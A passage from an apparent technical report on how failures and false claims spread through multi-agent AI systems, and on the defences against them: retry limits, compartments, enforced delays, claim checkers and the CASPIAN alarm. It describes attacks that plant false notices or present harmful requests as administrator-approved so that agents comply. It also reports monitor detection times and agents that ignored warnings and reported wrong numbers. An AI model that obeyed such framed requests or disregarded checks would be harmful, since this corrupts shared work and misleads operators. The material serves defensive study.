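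### How far the experiment applies

Zhang and Wang used one version of vLLM, one type of GPU and artificial prompts, and most settings had only two to four runs. They tested the queue caps and delayed cancellation on Qwen2.5 alone. If clients waited 600 seconds before timing out, the same loop could start only once the backlog reached about ten minutes.

New requests also kept arriving on schedule whether or not the server had answered earlier ones, as they would from Brooker's million website customers. A server might recover more easily if it served a small team of agents that each waited for one answer before sending the next request.

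The clients in this experiment added jitter, a random wait, before each retry, but the overload persisted because jitter can't make one server handle 2.4 times its capacity. Jitter does solve a problem that *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) reports from a test with 100 agents and a simulated model provider. After a brief fault, all the agents retried at the same fixed interval and hit the provider's rate limit together each time, and 25% of requests failed permanently.

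### Loops that agents create themselves

An agent can also overload a server by repeating its own steps, even without a surge or a timeout. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 open-source agent projects for loops that repeatedly call a model, tool or other agent without an effective limit. Their program, IAL-Scan, which examines code without running it, flagged 74 such loops. The researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects.

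The most common kinds were:

- retries without a limit (17)
- repeated tool calls without a limit (16)
- conversations between agents without a limit on turns (14)

In NVIDIA's code for a virtual assistant, for example, if the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. The code doesn't limit the number of retries, and each one sends a longer conversation than the call before it.

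The 47 projects are only 0.7% of those searched, though this is probably an undercount. When the researchers checked extra warnings from two other methods, they found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed. A loop without a limit could continue indefinitely, but it may never do so if the model almost always returns a usable answer.

The model server's controls are poorly suited to these loops. Each pass sends a new request with a slightly different prompt, so a retry budget would count it as a first attempt, and coalescing would have no identical request to merge it with. The agent's own software has to limit the loops.

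### Caps on steps, tokens and spending

Popular toolkits for building agents, such as LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, can already stop an agent after a set number of steps. This cap works like a rate limit inside the agent, but it limits steps per task rather than per minute.

A cap on steps is simple but only loosely limits cost. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to an agent's history, and the agent sends the whole history to the model every time. In 20 steps it sends

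1,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 20) = 210,000 tokens

In 40 steps it sends 820,000 tokens, nearly four times as many. A token budget limits this growth directly. A spending cap can also cover paid tools and price differences between models.

The cap must cover the entire loop. Hou and colleagues give the example of an agent that has a limit on its turns but runs inside a larger loop, where an evaluator keeps sending the work back. The inner limit does nothing to stop the outer loop. If the inner limit is 10 model calls, the outer limit is 5 rounds and the client makes up to 4 attempts at each call, one task can still send

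10 × 5 × 4 = 200 requests

The limits multiply, just as retries do in a chain of services. A single budget for the whole task avoids this. The research assistant's planner might have 500,000 tokens for a question and give each worker a share. Hou and colleagues recommend that toolkits provide budgets by default and apply them across the whole loop.

A cap can also stop a healthy task that is difficult and only one step from finishing. The software should then save the work and report that the task reached its limit, so that nobody mistakes a partial answer for a complete one and a person can decide whether to allow more steps.

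### When many agents share a service

Coding agents depend on services besides the model server, such as GitHub, where developers store and share code. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* reports that monthly commits, or saved changes to code, rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and August 2026. It doesn't say how much of the growth came from agents.

On 17 August a new peak in traffic caused an outage of more than seven hours. Errors in Copilot, GitHub's AI coding product, made client software retry repeatedly, which slowed recovery. Engineers blocked the requests that triggered the retries and let traffic return gradually. GitHub is now applying retry limits and retry budgets to calls between its services.

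In its availability report for August, GitHub (2026) also describes a database overload on 26 August. GitHub had no automatic circuit breaker to slow incoming work, so engineers had to limit it by hand. At first they set the limit too high to fully protect the database. GitHub plans to add a breaker that responds to early signs of strain.

Rate limits had themselves disrupted GitHub's agents earlier in the year. According to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026), a limit on 10 February was too low for the demand for one model, and agents failed partway through a conversation for about half of the people using that model in a popular code editor.

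A worse false trip occurred at GitHub on 9 April, according to the company's availability report for that month (GitHub, 2026). A bug applied a rate limit meant for one customer's installation to everyone. Later that day, an internal service exceeded its own limit, and a second bug kept the restriction in place after it should have ended. Across the two incidents, about 84% of requests to start a coding-agent session were delayed, and the wait reached 54 minutes, compared with the usual 15 to 40 seconds.

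Pandey and Singh describe a similar reset failure in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different model providers. LiteLLM used a counter to limit the number of requests in progress. The counter went up when a request started and down when it ended, but if the provider failed, it might not go down. After enough failures the counter reached the limit and stayed there, so LiteLLM refused every new request although none was in progress. Pandey and Singh suggest making such counts expire after a set time.

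Limits on each client can also miss a load that comes from many places. On 27 April, scrapers sent GitHub search requests from more than 600,000 internet addresses, in a pattern designed to avoid its rate limits. Up to 65% of searches on some services failed. A large group of agents could produce a similar load without trying to evade a limit, if each stayed within its own allowance.

### Agents as repairers

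Companies also increasingly use agents to repair failing systems. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents on 90 faults in working copies of web applications, including some metastable failures. In one, a hotel-booking application received 3,000 requests a second, had a connection timeout of only 50 milliseconds and allowed 30 retries. A brief load on its processors was enough to start a lasting retry storm.

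Each metastable problem combined a fault, such as these retry settings, with a limit on resources such as processing power or memory. The limit produced no error messages, so an agent could find it only by inspecting the system's configuration.

Clark and colleagues tested agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The agents usually found the faulty setting, but none identified both causes and how they interacted. In one run, OpenAI's Codex found the resource limit and then dismissed the faulty setting as a side effect. In another, an agent blamed a network delay that did not exist. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

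Some agents restored service anyway by correcting the setting and restarting the affected programs, which cleared the accumulated retries. An agent can therefore be useful for resetting a system even when its diagnosis is incomplete. But the resource limit remains, so the application has no more spare capacity for the next spike than before.

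## Firebreaks: barriers set in advance, from forests to agents that share one model

The hard part of building a firebreak is deciding where to put it without knowing where the failure will start. Physicists have studied that choice using a simplified model of a forest on a grid.

### When a fire can cross the forest

Each square of the grid either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square. If it hits a tree, the fire spreads to the trees directly above, below, left and right, and continues until it has burned every tree connected to the first.

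In a randomly planted forest, how far a fire spreads depends mainly on the density, the share of squares with a tree. At low density the trees stand in small separate clusters, and a fire burns only one of them. At a critical density called the percolation threshold, about 59% on a large square grid, a connected cluster first stretches from one side of the grid to the other. Fires stay small until the density passes this threshold, after which a single spark can burn across the forest. The threshold corresponds to the point in the earlier calculation for agents at which each failure causes one new failure on average.

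Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, a physics paper first circulated in 1998, measure a forest's yield as the share of squares that still hold a tree after one spark. For a very large random forest, the yield is

Y = ρ − P²

where ρ is the density and P is the share of squares in the giant cluster. The spark hits that cluster with probability P and then burns a share P of the grid. At a density of 50% there is no giant cluster, so the yield is about 50%. At 80% nearly every tree belongs to the giant cluster, and the yield drops to about 0.8 − 0.8², or 16%. A random forest does best at the threshold, with a yield of about 59%.

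### Where the best firebreaks go

Carlson and Doyle then let a designer choose which squares to leave empty, given the chance of a spark at each one. They tried two methods on a grid of 32 by 32 squares. In one, a computer searched for the best set of straight firebreaks. In the other, it started with an empty grid and added trees one at a time, placing each where it would raise the expected yield most. The second method produced compact patches of trees separated by thin lines of empty squares, with yields above 90%.

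Both methods make small patches where sparks are common and leave large patches where they are rare. An example shows why. In a patch of 11 by 11 squares with a tree in every square, clearing the middle column to make a firebreak removes 11 trees and leaves two halves of 55. The table gives the average number of trees that survive if a spark is equally likely to hit any square in the patch.

| Firebreak | 40% chance of a spark | 4% chance of a spark |
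|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 116 |
| Complete | 90 | 108 |
| With one tree growing in it | 70 | 107 |

The firebreak saves more trees than are cleared to make it only where sparks are common. In the last row, a single tree in the gap lets the fire through, which leaves the patch worse off than if nobody had cleared anything.

Carlson and Doyle found the same fragility across the whole forest. When they scattered sparks evenly over a layout designed for sparks concentrated in one area, large fires became more common than small ones, because the large patches cover the most ground. Even when sparks fall as expected, fire sizes follow a power law, with large fires rare but far from negligible. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (2002) later derived the power law mathematically. A designer can allow for gaps and unexpected sparks, but doing so lowers the yield.

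However, the model makes fires look too easy to contain. On a grid of a million by a million squares, clearing every thousandth row and column removes only 0.2% of the trees, and no fire can then burn more than about a millionth of the forest. *Highly optimized tolerance and power laws in dense and sparse resource regimes* (2005) calls this an intrinsic flaw in how the model treats the resources needed to stop fires. Carlson and Doyle themselves say the model is at best remotely connected with forest management.

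Each barrier between agents also blocks useful messages, so the losses from barriers don't become negligible as the system grows. But agent systems probably share the forest's fragility. A company that expects malicious instructions to arrive through web pages might put strict barriers around its browsing agents and let 50 internal agents share files freely. A poisoned document from a trusted supplier could then spread among all 50. A forgotten shared folder could also carry it past a barrier, as the tree in the firebreak does with fire.

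### How fast filters had to stop computer worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. In July 2001 the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Administrators blocked its traffic by hand, which protected parts of the internet but did not stop the worm. Fixing the flaw on most of the affected machines took 16 days.

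Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), simulated how quickly a defence would have had to act. They compared two kinds of filter, one that blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected and one that blocks any message containing the worm's code. At first they assumed that every machine on the internet had the filter.

A Code-Red machine tried 10 random addresses a second out of about 4.3 billion, of which 360,000 belonged to vulnerable machines. On average it needed

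4.3 billion / (10 × 360,000) ≈ 1,200 seconds

or 20 minutes, to find its first new victim. If the filters cut it off sooner than that, it causes less than one new infection on average, and the outbreak dies out. The simulations agreed. Blocking infected machines kept the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines if the filters reacted within 20 minutes. Blocking the worm's code achieved the same with a reaction time of up to two hours, because one detection was enough to stop every copy, including those on machines nobody had identified.

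Faster worms left much less time. To keep infections to 10% when a worm tried 100 addresses a second, filters using the first method had to act within 3 minutes, and those using the second within 18 minutes. At 1,000 addresses a second, even the second method had to work within about 2 minutes.

The filters also had to cover nearly the whole internet. A worm as fast as Code-Red still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day when the reaction took two hours and filters surrounded three quarters of customer networks. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept it below 5%, because most traffic passes through those providers.

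Filters at the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 18% against a worm ten times as fast as Code-Red, however quickly the filters reacted. Those providers covered 98.9% of the paths between vulnerable machines. Through the remaining 1.1%, an infected machine could still reach seven or eight vulnerable machines a day at the faster speed, but fewer than one at Code-Red's speed. A barrier with a small gap may therefore contain a slow failure but not a fast one.

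Moore and colleagues concluded that detection and filtering had to be automatic. The SQL Slammer worm had already supported this conclusion in January 2003, when it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. People could still write the repair and decide when to lift the filters, but they could not block the initial spread in time.

The same division of work makes sense for agents that exchange messages every few seconds. A cap on new contacts can give some extra time to respond. Moore and colleagues cite a proposal to limit how often each machine may contact new ones, which could slow a worm by up to ten times. A tenfold slowdown would stretch Code-Red's 20 minutes to more than three hours, though infections would still grow exponentially.

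Filtering by content will probably work less well for agents than it did in these simulations. It depends on recognising the same code each time, so if a worm rewrites itself for each victim, the defender has to go back to blocking machines one by one. Language models routinely reword what they pass on, so a filter that looks for the exact text of a malicious instruction could miss it after just one agent has relayed it.

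### Compartments in a large population of agents

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply percolation to agents directly. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in their own names, and they describe the work as preliminary. They picture a large population of agents with random links between them, through shared tools or login credentials for example. If each agent has c links on average and a fault crosses each link with probability q, the number that matters is

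β = c × q

which is the product of links and transmission from the start of this report. With β below 1, an outbreak reaches only a few agents. Above 1, it can reach a share S of the whole population, where

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

The right-hand side is the probability that at least one of an agent's links transmits the fault from an agent that has it. With four links and a transmission probability of 0.4, β is 1.6 and S is about 64%. Unlike the earlier calculation, this formula accounts for agents that already have the fault. S is also the chance that a fault starting at a random agent becomes a large outbreak, so in this example the fault dies out early in the other 36% of cases.

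Segmentation divides the population into compartments with no links between them. With β at 2, a large outbreak reaches 80% of an undivided population. With segmentation, it still reaches 80% of the compartment where it starts, but that is only 20% of the total population with four equal compartments and 5% with 16. This limit holds only if the fault starts in a single compartment. If an attacker can plant it in all 16, it still reaches 80% of the population.

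Agents can also pass on a fault by persuasion. A compromised agent may write to a healthy one and present a harmful request as authorised, and the second agent then carries it out with its own valid permissions. Nagaraj and Lee add this route to the first. If an agent can write to c′ others and each complies with probability p, the total becomes

β = cq + c′p

A company that measures only its technical links can wrongly conclude that it is safe. If those links contribute 0.8 and messages add 0.4, the total is 1.2, and a large outbreak would reach 31% of the agents. If messages alone contribute more than 1, dividing the technical network into compartments no longer limits the outbreak, because the messages cross every boundary.

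Adding the two numbers assumes that a persuaded agent can spread the fault by both routes. If it can only persuade other agents, whether the outbreak grows depends on the larger number, and at 0.8 and 0.4 it stays small. Nagaraj and Lee think the first case is usually closer to the truth where agents share a workspace, because the harmful action is often writing something that other agents read.

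### The same model in every compartment

As with the misread date in the research assistant, no arrangement of links protects against a fault in a model that every agent uses. A bad update to that model would reach all 16 compartments at once.

Nagaraj and Lee give an example with invented numbers. In 3% of periods the shared model fails, and every agent does one unit of harm. Each agent also does 0.15 units of harm on average through mistakes of its own. In a large population the individual mistakes even out, so an ordinary period brings about 0.15 units per agent. The worst 5% of periods include all of those in which the model fails, so their average is

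0.15 + (3/5 × 1) = 0.75

Without the shared fault, the figure would approach 0.15. It stays at 0.75 whether the company runs a hundred agents or a million, because every additional agent has the same fault.

The obvious remedy is to run different models. If half the agents in the example use a second model that also fails in 3% of periods, independently of the first, the chance that all the agents fail at once drops from 3% to 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%. But the chance that exactly half of them fail rises to 5.8%, so the average harm stays the same. Having fewer total failures but more partial ones is an improvement if the healthy half can keep essential work going.

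The benefit depends on how often the two models fail together. If half of each model's failures also affect the other, the chance of a total failure is about 1.5%, half what it was with one model.

Recent experiments give some reason to expect shared mistakes. The three models in Wang and Saxena's trading simulation each usually sold after the same unsourced report. Nagaraj and Lee describe an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models traded on signals that used red for good news and green for bad. About a quarter of all decisions became plain errors, such as buying on bad news, although the instructions stated the probabilities in full. Hansen and Lee suspect that the models had learned a human colour convention. Different companies train their models on much of the same human writing, so several models could easily share such a habit. Neither experiment measures how often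 two models fail on the same task, which a company would need to know for the calculation above.

Using a mix of models may also stop some kinds of attack better than others. A technical exploit often works against only one piece of software, while a persuasive false request is written for a task, such as paying an invoice, and might work on any model that does the task.

According to Nagaraj and Lee, agents on different models can fail together without sharing a fault if they copy each other more when conditions are bad. In their example, an agent normally adds 10% of its peers' average harm to its own, but adds 60% under stress. Average harm across the population therefore rises from 0.17 to 0.38 units when stress is high. They call the increase in copying under stress an untested conjecture.

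### Irreversible actions

The most striking result in the monograph concerns harm that nobody can undo, such as a deleted database or a completed payment. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that no control acting while the agents run can lower its probability. If irreversible accidents happen at random at an average rate Λ, the probability of at least one during a time T is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

With one accident every 1,000 days on average, the probability of at least one accident in a year is about 31%. In the model, adding monitors or making the company's circuit breakers trip faster doesn't change that probability. Only lowering Λ does, and the way to lower it is to make the dangerous action unavailable to the agents. If that prevents nine accidents in ten, the probability drops to about 3.6%.

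The result follows almost directly from two assumptions. The action takes no time, so a monitor detects it only when it is complete, and the controls do not affect how often such actions occur. The monograph's simulations show the same probability under every control, but their accident times were set independently of the controls, so they illustrate the assumptions but cannot test them.

The second assumption is doubtful for any accident that gives some warning. A compromised agent might behave oddly from the start and make a fraudulent payment at a random moment, after an hour on average. If a circuit breaker stops the agent after 6 minutes, the chance that the payment has already gone through is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. If the breaker takes an hour, the chance is 63%. A faster breaker therefore makes irreversible harm less likely in this case. The result does hold for an agent that makes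 a single disastrous decision without any earlier sign.

An enforced delay removes the first assumption. If a payment waits an hour before it becomes final, a monitor or a person can still cancel it. Nagaraj and Lee accept that a delay longer than the time needed to detect and react makes the harm partly controllable, but they count the delay itself as prevention because it changes what the agent can do. Their disagreement with people who trust circuit breakers is therefore smaller than it first appears, since a breaker can work on irreversible actions if someone has built in the time for it to act.

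The delay needed depends mostly on how often the monitor checks. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, a monitor needs about 35 checks to establish with confidence that a trading agent has started to misbehave. That takes 3.5 seconds at ten checks a second, but about 17 minutes at one check every 30 seconds, so a one-minute delay would be long enough only at the faster rate. If the company tolerated ten times as many false alarms, the monitor would need about 24 checks, which would still take 12 minutes at the slower rate.

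The review during the delay must also be good enough for the volume of work. If it blocks 90% of the dangerous actions, the annual probability in the earlier example falls from 31% to 3.6%, the same as if the company had made 90% of them impossible. But in another of the monograph's invented examples, review still leaves about 6.6 irreversible accidents per 10,000 sessions, or about 660 a year at a million sessions a year. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent may also approve the same actions that the agent gets wrong.

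Some operators already rely on prevention for actions like these. Nagaraj and Lee cite the limits that stop oversized stock orders before they reach the exchange. Similarly, a company can give a coding agent read-only access to live data, or give a customer-service agent no way to issue payments.

### What each barrier costs

Fewer links, different models and fewer permissions all have drawbacks, which the monograph does not measure. In its one worked example, Nagaraj and Lee assume that a unit of prevention costs four times as much as a unit of review. The cheapest acceptable design still makes 99% of the dangerous actions impossible. They chose all the numbers in the monograph, including these costs, for illustration, so the 99% is not advice for any real company.

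Fewer links mean more repeated work. If four teams of agents need summaries of the same 100 documents, one team can write them and share them. Without links between the teams, each has to write its own, for a total of 400 summaries. A company could let the teams share results through a single checkpoint that examines everything passing between them. This avoids the repeated work, but all four teams depend on one check, and a fault that gets past it can reach them all.

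Using a second model means testing every prompt and tool twice, and the second model may be worse. If it fails in 6% of periods while the first fails in 3%, and half the agents use it, average harm from model failures rises by half. Updating the model in one compartment at a time, as large websites do with their cells, takes less work and gives some of the same protection, but not against a flaw that the old and new versions share.

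Removing a permission from an agent returns work to people. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and the company stops it from paying more than $200 at a time. If 30 refunds a day exceed the limit and each takes a person four minutes, staff spend two hours a day on them. The company also has to limit the total the agent can pay out in a day. Otherwise a faulty agent could still refund $200,000 a day in 1,000 payments of $200 each.

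Removing the permission is the safest of the three barriers against irreversible harm, because it works whether the fault comes through a link, a message or the model itself. If the agents are useless without that permission, the next best choice is a delay with an independent check. Barriers based on links and models matter more when people can repair the harm and the aim is to keep most of the system working in the meantime.

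Companies may still invest too little in prevention, even when it is worth the cost. A bank that restricts its agents bears the full cost, but part of the benefit goes to other banks that its agents could have harmed. Nagaraj and Lee therefore argue for regulation, and in particular for limiting in advance how much the financial system depends on any single AI model. Their own model can't determine where the limit should be, because that would require an estimate of how often a shared AI model fails everywhere at once. They point out that the historical record may contain one such event or none.

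## Agents that repeat each other's errors: quarantining suspect claims

Barriers limit how far a false claim can spread, but someone still has to notice that it is false. A circuit breaker that counts failed calls won't detect it. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that about 75% of failures were silent. These failures, such as a wrong fact or a missing part of the answer, were discovered only when someone inspected the output. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documented failures in one working agent system over eight weeks. People reading the system's output caught about 70% of the silent failures, while the automated tests and health checks mostly passed.

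The signal therefore has to come from the content. In a few cases, software can test the content exactly.

### Wrong numbers that look normal

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, studied agents that look up numbers through APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data. If an agent slightly misnames a search filter, many APIs ignore the filter and still return a number. Of 15 public research APIs, 11 had at least one silent fault like this, and one count was 691 times too large.

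Their program, SilentGuard, catches many such errors by sending two more queries. Suppose an agent asks how many samples are both human and from the liver. That number plus the number of human samples from elsewhere must equal the total number of human samples. If there are 120 human samples and the API ignores the liver filter, it returns 120 for each part, and the parts add up to 240 instead of 120.

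The table shows how often agents gave a wrong answer when the API had a silent fault, averaged over seven open models.

| Response to the fault | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% |
| Warn the agent and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withhold the number | 1.7% |

Agents often mentioned the warning and then reported the number anyway. Quarantine worked because the software around the model enforced it and didn't leave the decision to the model.

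However, SilentGuard mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. If a quarter of tasks had faults, the agents would answer 67% of tasks instead of 90%, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong instead of 24.6%. It also did worse on six new kinds of fault that the researchers wrote after finishing the program, where wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5% and correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. Most of what agents tell each other contains no arithmetic for SilentGuard to test.

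### One planted error in six toolkits

In *From Spark to Fire*, researchers planted a single error in teams of three or four agents built with six popular toolkits. The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, and they added it to the first agent's standing instructions. Every agent ended up relying on the notice with five of the toolkits, and 89.2% did on average with LangChain. Several teams included a reviewer, but that didn't reliably stop the spread. Reid and colleagues call it conformity bias when agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently.

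An error's starting point greatly affected how far it spread. In a LangGraph team, where a supervisor hands out the work, an error planted in the supervisor reached every agent, while one planted in a worker had an average infection rate of 9.7%.

The wording of a false claim also affected how often it corrupted the final result. In a separate test, the researchers put a false claim in a message instead of in an agent's instructions. A plainly stated claim seldom corrupted the result, but one presented as company policy or as approved by an administrator did so in 85–100% of runs with every toolkit except CrewAI, where the figure was 32–52%.

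### When a claim grows

To explain the spread, *From Spark to Fire* uses a model of one false claim. An agent adopts the claim if it asserts it or relies on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it. The model has four ingredients:

- sᵢ, the probability that agent i has adopted the claim
- β, the probability that an agent with the claim passes it to a given reader in one round of messages
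- δ, the probability that an agent drops the claim in one round
- A, a matrix with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's messages and a 0 elsewhere

An agent may adopt the claim from any of the agents it reads. Each of them fails to pass it on with probability 1 − βsⱼ, so the probability in the next round is

sᵢ(next) = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)]

where the product ∏ covers all the agents that agent i reads. The first part is the chance that the agent already had the claim and kept it, and the rest is the chance that it has just adopted it.

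Early on, every s is small. Then 1 − sᵢ is close to 1, and the square bracket is close to β times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities. For the whole team this gives

s(next) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves s unchanged. After a few rounds, multiplying by A has about the same effect as multiplying by its spectral radius ρ(A), the size of its largest eigenvalue. The claim then grows by a factor of

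1 − δ + βρ(A)

per round, which is above 1 when βρ(A) > δ.

If every agent reads k others, ρ(A) is k. An agent keeps the claim for 1/δ rounds on average and passes it to about βk others per round, so the condition again means that each agent with the claim causes more than one new case.

The researchers' best fit for five agents that all read each other was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. The table compares that team with a ring in which each agent reads only its two neighbours, assuming the same β and δ.

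| Arrangement | ρ(A) | Early growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| All agents linked | 4 | 0.975 + 0.37 × 4 = 2.46 |
| Ring | 2 | 0.975 + 0.37 × 2 = 1.72 |

Removing some links between agents slows the claim's spread but doesn't stop it. Stopping it would require a ρ(A) below about 0.07 (0.025/0.37), but even two agents that read each other have a ρ(A) of 1.

Checking claims changes β and δ instead. Suppose checks block three quarters of transmissions, which lowers β to about 0.09, and give each agent that holds the claim a 40% chance of dropping it each round (δ = 0.4). In the fully linked team, βρ(A) is then 0.37, just below δ, so the claim dies out. In the ring, a δ of 0.2 would be enough because each agent has fewer links.

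The fitted values come from a simple test in which agents passed on a random codeword. Agents have no reason to doubt a codeword, so δ may be higher for a claim that looks wrong. Each fit also estimated two numbers from only four points on a curve, so a close match was not hard to achieve. A separate fit to logs of attacks on AutoGen, whose agents also share all messages, gave a similar β of 0.363 and a δ of 0.002.

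In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) tested how the number of links between agents affects the spread of a false claim, using six copies of the model Grok 4.3. A false claim from one agent misled an average of 0.67 neighbours when the agents were linked in a ring, 1.33 when each had four links and 1.67 when all were linked to each other. In every arrangement, a third of the agents that received the claim adopted it, so extra links did harm only by exposing more agents. The researchers told the agents how reliable each source was, and the agents followed those figures in all 420 decisions, so the test gives little evidence of how gullible agents normally are.

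Fewer links also mean fewer chances to correct a mistake. Niu and colleagues consider agents that are each independently right 65% of the time and take a majority vote with their neighbours. By their formula, an agent with two neighbours is right 72% of the time and one with four is right 76% of the time, but it takes 16 neighbours to reach 90%.

### Why the condition fails for a chain

In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the one before it, so a claim never returns to an agent that has passed it on. ρ(A) is therefore 0, and the condition predicts no growth however large β is. But in the codeword test, 92% of the agents in the five-agent chain ended up repeating the word. The fitted β was 0.92, so a claim starting with the first agent has a 0.92⁴, or 72%, probability of passing all four links at the first attempt.

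The condition describes growth over many rounds, which a claim can sustain only if it circulates. In a chain, the claim would eventually fade, but at the fitted δ of 0.005 the first agent would still have a 50% chance of holding it after about 139 rounds, and the test lasted five. *From Spark to Fire* doesn't mention that its chain has a ρ(A) of zero, though it calls the risk measure based on ρ(A) a "theoretical heuristic" and not a guarantee. Niu and colleagues derive a similar condition and limit it to irreducible networks, in which a claim can get from any agent to any other.

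For a chain, it is more useful to count how many agents the claim is likely to reach. On the first attempt at each link, the average is

0.92 + 0.92² + 0.92³ + 0.92⁴ ≈ 3.3

of the four later agents. A check that lowers β to 0.2 on the first link reduces this to 0.7, while the same check on the last link reduces it only to 2.7.

### Checking messages claim by claim

The defence in *From Spark to Fire* leaves the links alone. A program sits between the agents and handles each message in four steps:

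1. It splits the message into single claims that it can check separately.
2. It compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed. The record also shows where each claim came from and which others it supports or contradicts.
3. It passes claims that the record supports and blocks those that the record contradicts. For uncertain claims, Speed mode adds a warning label and passes them on, Balanced mode checks those from influential agents, such as one that writes summaries, and Strict mode checks them all. These checks use outside evidence and another call to a language model.
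4. It returns a message with a blocked claim to the sender, along with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a set number of attempts, it removes any claim that the record still contradicts and sends the rest.

Suppose a worker writes that a trial had 240 patients and ended in July, but the record shows it ended in May. The program can pass the number and send back the date, whereas a filter that judges whole messages would have to pass or block both.

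The researchers tested the program on three toolkits, with a false claim planted in every run. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Result free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Filter for whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
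| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The whole-message filter replaced anything it flagged as unsafe with a placeholder, which often left nothing usable. Strict mode used nearly twice as many tokens per usable result as Balanced mode, but would produce only two more usable results in 100 runs.

The 89% for Speed mode is an average of widely varying results. With LangGraph and a claim presented as policy, the figure was 58.3%. A third of the runs used the plainly worded claim, which usually failed even without a defence. Excluding those runs lowers the average to about 86%.

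Detection alone barely helped. When the program still screened claims but no longer blocked or returned them, 3.1% of results were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% without any defence. SilentGuard's warnings had failed in the same way.

The program also slowed the spread without reversing it. In an AutoGen team, Speed mode cut the fitted β from 0.26 to 0.05, and the share of agents that ended up with the claim fell from 76% to 17%. But βρ(A) stayed above δ, so the claim still spread early on, by about 15% per round instead of about 68%. At that rate, the number of agents with the claim doubles in five rounds, so the defence might protect a team less well if its agents exchange messages for days.

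### An alarm that watches several channels

A program that reads only messages can miss a claim that travels through a shared file or a tool's output. Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, built an alarm that monitors messages, shared memory, tools, and data about how the agents run, such as delays and errors. After each turn, it estimates how much each agent's activity helps predict another agent's behaviour, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It does not judge whether the claims themselves are true.

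The estimates form a matrix of influence. CASPIAN tracks the matrix's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of its two main patterns, and calculates the gap

g = 1 − λ₂/λ₁

In a cascade, influence grows and the gap between λ₁ and λ₂, measured as a fraction of λ₁, narrows. If λ₁ rises from 1.0 to 1.5 while λ₂ rises from 0.3 to 1.2, the gap drops from 0.7 to 0.2, and CASPIAN issues an early warning. Activity may also surge during ordinary teamwork, but the gap stays wide.

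It confirms the warning at once if a strong enough path runs through the team and influence has also either changed abruptly or spread over several channels. Otherwise it waits 1/g turns (five in this example) and sounds the alarm if the warning held for at least half of them and influence changed abruptly or spread in that time. In practice, the test for an abrupt change adds almost nothing, because it is met whenever the gap narrows. It requires the rise in λ₂/λ₁, divided by the ratio's previous value, to exceed the rise itself, and the previous value is below 1.

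Venkatesh and colleagues tested CASPIAN on 2,908 recorded runs, about three quarters of which contained an attack. At a threshold that would flag 5% of harmless runs, it identified 79% of attacks, compared with 61% when it used messages alone. Its live alarm went off within five turns in 74% of attacks. With AutoGen, that figure was 79%, compared with 52% for the best earlier detector. CASPIAN added less than 1% to the running time.

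The 5% threshold applies to scores calculated over a whole run, so it isn't the live alarm's false-alarm rate, which the paper doesn't give. Even a 5% false-alarm rate would be a problem where attacks are rare. If 100 out of 10,000 runs contained an attack, the alarm would catch 79 attacks and sound in 495 harmless runs. It would hardly be practical to halt the team at every alarm, but the alarm could switch the claim checker from Speed to Strict mode. CASPIAN doesn't block anything, but it identifies the agent where the trouble probably began, and it did so correctly in 73–86% of successful attacks.

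### Checkers with the same blind spots

A checker is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agents it checks. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models answering questions about medical images were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even though the researchers hid where it came from.

Using several checkers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

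The overlap is sometimes smaller. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models as checkers of research and coding work, and their errors overlapped by only 16–21% on average. Because the overlap varies, an operator should measure which models fail on the same items before combining them. An exact test like SilentGuard's doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

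### True claims held back

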